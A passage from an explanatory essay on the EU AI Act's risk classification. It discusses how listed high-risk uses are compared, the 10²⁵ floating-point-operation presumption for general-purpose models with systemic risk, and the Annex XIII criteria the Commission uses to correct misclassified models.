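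The word "equivalent" is also ambiguous, because it could mean equivalent to the least risky listed use or to the average. Suppose experts could rate risks on an agreed scale, and rated three listed uses 4, 6 and 8 and a new one 5. The new use would qualify when compared with the least risky entry but not with the average, which is 6. If the use rated 8 later left the list, the average would fall to 5 and the new use would qualify under both readings. Comparing a candidate with the average would therefore reintroduce some of AHP's dependence on the other entries, even though the Act contains no arithmetic.

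Weights would make the trade-offs visible and the results easier to predict, but they would also allow low ratings on several minor criteria to offset a high rating on a serious one, as in Canada. Officials who use judgement can treat a combination of dangers as worse than the sum of its parts. Under the Act, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights can never count as easily reversible, which usefully limits that judgement. A similar rule for one or two other criteria would make decisions more consistent without requiring a score.

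### The 10²⁵ threshold for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has a separate test for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers of these models have extra duties, including evaluating the model, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

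Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, while one of the same size trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above it. The two models would probably have very similar abilities.

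A developer can calculate the number for this test before training begins, and nobody has to weigh one criterion against another. But computation measures neither likelihood nor harm. As training methods improve, less computation can produce the same capabilities, so a dangerous model could stay below the threshold.

The Act allows for models that the threshold misclassifies. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission bases that decision on the criteria in Annex XIII: parameters, data, training computation, types of input and output, performance on tests, reach in the EU market and number of users. These criteria have no weights either, although the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered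 business users in the EU.

New models also affect the definition and the threshold differently. The definition compares a model with "the most advanced models", so an older model could stop matching the best when a better one appears, even though it is as capable as before. Dividing ratings by the largest one in the column has a similar effect when someone adds a more severe hazard. The 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, so new models do not remove old ones from the class. The class will grow as computing becomes cheaper, and a model just above the threshold will have the same legal status as one trained with a hundred times as much computation.
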